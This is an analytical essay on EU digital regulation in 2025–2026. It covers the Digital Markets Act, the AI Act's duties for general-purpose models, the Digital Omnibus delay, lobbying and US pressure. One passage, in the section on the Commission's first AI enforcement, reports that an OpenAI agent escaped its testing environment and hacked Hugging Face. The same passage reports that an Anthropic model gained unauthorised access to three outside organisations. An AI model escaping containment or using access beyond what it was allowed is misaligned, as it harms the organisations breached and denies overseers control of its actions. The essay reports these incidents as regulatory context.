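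The largest companies remain dominant. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, puts Google's share of the European search market at 87 percent and the combined share of Apple and Google in the app store market at 95 percent. The Commission puts Google's search share above 90 percent. CEPA wrote before the July decisions that few people, even in Europe, saw the DMA bringing real change to the market. It repeated a Brussels joke that the real enforcement of the DMA is happening in the United States, and it considers an American court order against Apple's commissions arguably the biggest change to digital markets anywhere.

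In November 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, published a more damning study that it had funded. The association's summary, *Study Finds EU Digital Markets Act Has Failed to Deliver Promised Benefits* (Jones, 2026), reports that the law imposed high compliance costs, delayed new services and added steps to familiar ones, while Europeans noticed little improvement in prices, privacy or quality. The funding is a reason for caution, especially because gatekeepers themselves decided to delay some services and chose how to redesign others.

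Independent research supports part of the complaint. In *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (2024), the economists Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi studied what happened when Google removed direct links to Google Maps from its European search results. Google Maps became less convenient to use and people searched for it more often, but they found no comparable increase in searches for rival map services.

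An experiment in the United States helps to explain why. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), found that making Google users choose a search engine raised Microsoft Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. Many users apparently avoid rival search engines because they have never properly tried them, and a choice screen does little to change that. The Android order might do more, since it would let a rival assistant offer features that people notice.

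The Commission's account of the search data also gives a reason to doubt CCIA's verdict. If nobody used Google's first offer because Google had removed nearly everything useful, the poor result is as much evidence of weak compliance as of a bad law. The stricter terms have not taken effect yet. So far, the DMA has changed how gatekeepers behave in Europe without measurably reducing their dominance in search or app stores. Even if Google's share falls after 2027, it will be hard to attribute the drop to the law, because people are already moving from conventional search to AI chatbots.

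### The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform other businesses, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

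Systemic risk means the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed this level by 2023. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

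The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, covers these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and other leading developers signed it, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission warned that companies that did not sign the code might receive more requests for information.

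### The Commission's first use of its AI powers

For the first year, companies had duties but the Commission could not punish breaches. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

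The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. The copyright and transparency requests went especially to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published the required summary of their training data. Some companies had therefore apparently ignored a clear duty that was fairly easy to meet while there was no penalty for doing so.

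The safety requests followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI developers to "get their house in order". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

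Regnier also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced", which was an overstatement, since the EU had postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The Commission has used its power to demand information about general-purpose models, but by early December 2026 it had announced no fines or recalls. Companies that could choose what to disclose a year earlier now face demands backed by fines. These demands may produce better evidence about how companies test and monitor their models, but it is too early to tell whether companies will change those practices as a result.

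### Models that a company uses only internally

The incidents also exposed a gap in the law. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. The Act's duties on general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it to others. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to its preamble, a developer also has no duties for a model it uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

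A model that stays inside a company is therefore generally outside these rules, though there are arguments for a wider reading. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the company later sells the model in Europe, its duty to manage systemic risk covers the model's whole life, starting with the main training run. An agent that breaks into another organisation may also affect the rights of people whose data it finds there. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but legislators had planned trials in mind, and an agent escaping from a closed test does not fit that description well.

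The Commission has not had to defend its view in court. KIberblick notes that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, though its authority may depend on this. If courts take the narrower view, the Commission could recall a dangerous model from European customers but could not stop the developer from running it on its own computers.

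## Did the EU yield to companies or to another state?

In December 2023 Bradford told Groupe d'études géopolitiques that neither foreign technology companies nor other governments, including those of the United States and China, "can fully evade" the EU's regulatory power. She also saw American and European goals converging, citing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. *Digital Empires* looks forward to the two powers joining forces against China's model. But she warned that the next American election could undo this convergence.

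Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration soon began treating European digital law as a trade barrier. In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. If companies persuaded the EU to delay, it lost a vertical battle to them before enforcement had begun. If the US government forced the delay, the EU lost a horizontal battle to another state. If Europeans changed their own minds, they were exercising their power to govern, though possibly unwisely.

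### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

An EU omnibus is a single law that amends several others. According to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on November 19, 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it on May 7, 2026. The AI Act had taken more than two and a half years to go from proposal to agreement. The omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

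| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

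The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose AI models. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, also applied from August 2, 2026.

The requirements for high-risk systems stayed largely the same, but they now apply to somewhat fewer systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into separate machinery rules, which the Commission must bring up to a similar standard by August 2028. It also clarifies that AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance has no safety function, which should keep some products out of the high-risk category.

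The delay will have effects after 2027, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the requirements for them apply. A company can keep selling such a system without meeting the requirements unless it significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities are treated less favourably. Each extra month of delay lets more systems qualify. The exemption will matter less for software that companies often redesign.

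The omnibus also strengthened the regulator in one respect. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise have supervised many of these. The change partly addresses Huq's complaint that the EU passes demanding laws and leaves others to enforce them.

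Raposo (2026) thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

### Did companies win the delay?

Technology companies did increase their spending on lobbying the EU. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry's annual lobbying budget rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated these totals from the EU's transparency register. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists Meta as the largest spender, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each.

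The €151 million covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025), so a large part of it did not come from the American giants. *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million* (Pisonero Hernández) reports a narrower count, in which large technology companies spent €73 million in 2026, ahead of banks at €66.7 million and energy companies at €52 million.

In January 2026 the same campaign groups argued that the EU's wider omnibus plans, which also covered the GDPR, were largely the result of this lobbying. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* summarises their claim that the Commission had adopted the companies' main messages. The spending figures cannot prove this, because technology companies also lobbied heavily against the Digital Markets Act, which passed anyway.

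In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but less than five months later the Commission proposed one. So business had a good deal of influence, but much of the pressure came from companies that the EU hopes to help grow.

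Lawmakers also reversed some of the Commission's concessions. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) describes the original proposal, which would have given companies until February 2027 to mark AI-generated content. The final law moved the deadline up to December 2026. The Commission had wanted to end the public registration requirement for systems that companies themselves judged not to be high-risk, but the final law kept a simpler form of registration. It also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

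Companies got a better deal on the high-risk delay than the Commission had proposed. Under its proposal, the duties would begin six or twelve months after technical standards became available, depending on the type of system, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan for, and they give companies the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

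Lobbying probably helped to postpone the high-risk rules, but the same law gives the Commission more control over the largest companies' AI, so it is hard to see it as those companies' work. Legislators who listen to companies and refuse some of their requests are still governing. If they postpone the rules again when companies object, it will be much harder to argue that the rules constrain anyone.

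### Did Washington force it?

American pressure was open and persistent. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. That August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept such taxes and rules. On November 24, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met European ministers in Brussels and offered to address the 50 percent American tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU took a more "balanced" approach to its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

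Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, so the offer cannot explain the proposal, although the earlier threats might. The omnibus also left alone the laws that Washington disliked most, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful and illegal content on online platforms. MacCarthy and Propp conclude that the Commission "has not caved", citing its actions against American companies. In the week of the proposal, it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. Within three weeks, it had opened competition cases against Meta and Google over AI and fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act.

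Their conclusion has held up fairly well. The Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act the day before the EU published the omnibus in July 2026. But enforcement of platform law does not explain why the EU weakened a different law, and American pressure had some success elsewhere. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce fees for heavy users of telecoms networks, which would have fallen mostly on American companies. In September its trade commissioner reportedly delayed a fine on Google's advertising business, but the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine days later. Washington seems to have been better at preventing new measures than at stopping the EU from using its existing powers.

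Even if American threats contributed to the AI delay, this would be poor evidence for Bremmer's claim that companies are powers in their own right. The companies would have needed tariffs, which only a government can impose. The delay would then be stronger evidence against Bradford's prediction about Europe, because she expected other governments to have little success in escaping EU rules.

### Europe's own reasons

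The EU's official explanation, given in the preamble to the omnibus, is that technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. The standards turn general requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, into procedures and tests, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline by a wide margin. Without standards, a small company selling hiring software would have had to work out for itself what the law required, or pay a consultant to do so.

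The problem was real, but it also shows that the EU lacked enough of the regulatory capacity that the Brussels effect requires. The EU wrote an ambitious law without making sure that the means of applying it would be ready in time. Companies are also partly involved in that failure, because they supply many of the experts who draft the standards.

The political mood had also changed. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe was falling behind economically, partly because of the burden of regulation. In 2025 Draghi and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, both called for a pause in the high-risk rules. MacCarthy and Propp think such domestic fears explain the omnibus better than American pressure does.

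The law's content supports them. It extends simpler procedures to small and medium-sized companies and gives special treatment to machinery, an industry in which Europe has many large manufacturers. An omnibus written to please Washington would probably have started with the Digital Markets Act. Still, the three explanations overlap, because lobbyists appealed to the fear of falling behind and Trump's tariffs made economic growth more urgent. The evidence best supports the view that Europe made its own decision, with encouragement from companies and less influence from Washington.

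### How companies enlist governments

The *Heidelberg Journal of International Law* published three reviews of "Digital Empires" in 2025, together with Bradford's response. In their introduction, *Digital Empires – A Review Symposium*, Wentker and Tuchtfeld (2025) observe that the book's view of world politics reflects the Biden presidency. Two of the reviews examine what happened once American companies openly sided with Biden's successor, Donald Trump.

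In *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, Tuchtfeld (2025) argues that the alliance between these companies and their government turns vertical battles (between governments and companies) into horizontal ones (between governments). A company that dislikes a European rule calls it censorship, the vice-president repeats the charge, and the White House threatens to treat fines as tariffs and retaliate. The Commission then has to consider exports of steel and cars when it decides a case about an app store. Bradford describes such shifts in the book, but Tuchtfeld thinks they have become far more intense.

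Tuchtfeld also believes that the United States has lost a check on its own government. American technology companies used to resist some government surveillance by complying as little as possible and going to court, but he thinks they have now given this up. He attributes their behaviour less to legal compulsion than to "strategic anticipatory obedience", which may come from conviction, commercial interest or fear of retaliation.

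Brazil illustrates the argument better than Europe does. Tuchtfeld discusses its Supreme Court, which blocked X across the country in 2024 for ignoring orders to remove content. X gave in after a few weeks, but the United States later took up its complaint. In July 2025, after Tuchtfeld wrote his review, Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the court's orders to American social media companies as well as the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro.

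Di Stefano (2025), in *Tech Companies in the Digital Wars*, argues that the companies play a more active part, exploiting conflicts between governments to win their own disputes with regulators. Her case is Meta. In 2018 and 2020, when scandals had badly damaged the company's reputation, Mark Zuckerberg called for clearer rules for the internet. Meta also adopted a human rights policy and set up an Oversight Board to review its content decisions. In January 2025 Zuckerberg instead promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that were "going after American companies", and accused Europe of institutionalising censorship.

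Di Stefano thinks Meta was protecting the same business model when it asked for rules and when it fought them. Asking for rules let it blame its failures on governments that had not regulated it, and finding a powerful ally put it in a position to fight. She expects China to benefit most, because the new alliance weakens European regulation and draws the United States away from its own market-driven model.

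The two reviewers disagree about whether the companies are obeying Trump or using him. If they are obeying him out of fear or calculation, as Tuchtfeld suspects, the American state has more control over them than before. If they are using him, as Di Stefano argues, they can borrow a state's power without having any of their own. Her evidence shows that Meta changed sides, but not that Meta benefited. The Commission fined Meta three months after Zuckerberg's announcement and later obtained changes to its advertising choices.

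### Bradford's response and her case against retreat

In *Digital Empires: A Response to Book Reviews*, Bradford (2025) concedes that she did not foresee how profoundly American politics would change. She had placed "considerable hope" in a coalition of democracies, which she now considers out of reach. She accepts that Brazil and India deserve more attention but is still not ready to call either a digital empire.

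Bradford writes that the greatest threat to the EU's model may be the EU's own declining commitment to it, an argument she had also made that April in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone. She traces the decline to Draghi's report and cites the Commission's decision to shelve a law on liability for harm caused by AI. She wrote this before the Commission proposed the omnibus, so the delay supports her diagnosis. MacCarthy and Propp report that when the proposal appeared, she said the EU was "moving away from the high water mark of regulation".

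She believes the retreat rests on a mistake about why Europe has produced so few large technology companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, a 2024 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, she argues that digital regulation is not the main reason. Her response names four others:

- Europe's digital market is still divided by national rules, so a start-up cannot easily expand across all 27 member states.
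- Its capital markets are also fragmented, and growing companies often have to look for money in the United States.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure expensive and discourage founders from taking risks.
- Europe attracts fewer of the world's best engineers and entrepreneurs than the United States does.

The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant before the GDPR began to apply. American companies also have to obey EU law when they sell in Europe, and they have prospered there. In 2023 she added that delaying regulation also does harm, because it gives the market leaders time to entrench themselves and makes them harder to regulate later.

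But regulation can do significant harm without being the main cause of the gap. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's Play store and that launches of new apps then fell by half. Bradford accepts that the GDPR costs small companies relatively more and so helps the largest ones. A European start-up must also meet European rules from its first day, while an American rival can grow at home before facing them.

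In the third review, *Taking Empires Seriously*, Reichman and Purnhagen (2025) argue that the European model will survive only if Europeans find its benefits large enough to justify its costs, and nobody has measured either very well. They suggest making compliance cheaper through simpler approvals, specialised advice and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. The omnibus does some of this. Bradford agrees that the EU must convince its citizens the model is worth defending, but listing other causes of the technology gap cannot convince them on its own.

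Her argument is stronger as a criticism of the delay than as a defence of every European rule. Postponing the high-risk duties does nothing about bankruptcy law or venture capital, and MacCarthy and Propp doubt that it will bring many European companies into the AI market. But the EU could postpone the duties in eight months, whereas its governments have failed for decades to create a common capital market. MacCarthy and Propp would prefer more active industrial policy, including subsidies and rules that favour European products. Bradford is wary of that too, and in 2023 she warned that other countries might copy European protectionism as readily as they had copied European privacy law.

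### Dependence on American suppliers

In her theory of the Brussels effect, Bradford treats Europe mainly as a customer too valuable for foreign companies to lose. But Europe also depends on those companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly 70 percent of the European cloud market, and European developers of large language models are far behind their American and Chinese competitors. A government that rents its computing from a foreign company has to think about what would happen if the service stopped.

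In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which is not an EU body. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said that it had not stopped providing services to the court, which later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source alternative. In this case, one government put pressure, through a company, on an institution that other governments had created.

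Huq finds a longer history of such power in *Underground Empire*, a 2023 book by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They describe how the United States gained influence after the Second World War by controlling the channels that carry the world's money and messages. Trump's threat to restrict chip exports applied the same method to digital regulation.

European leaders have begun to respond. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europe must not become a "vassal", while the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised digital sovereignty "where achievable". Mistral and the German software company SAP announced business software that European governments could use instead of American products. Bradford, who in 2023 doubted whether subsidies could secure sovereignty, now calls it urgent to reduce dependence on both American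 and Chinese technology.

American companies also depend on Europe. If they cut it off, they would lose a huge market and give their remaining foreign customers good reason to look for other suppliers. This makes a total withdrawal unlikely and helps explain why the Commission has kept fining them. But a threat can influence officials even if nobody expects the White House to carry it out in full. The EU can probably withstand a dispute over one company's fine more easily than one that puts its cloud services, chips and steel exports all at risk.
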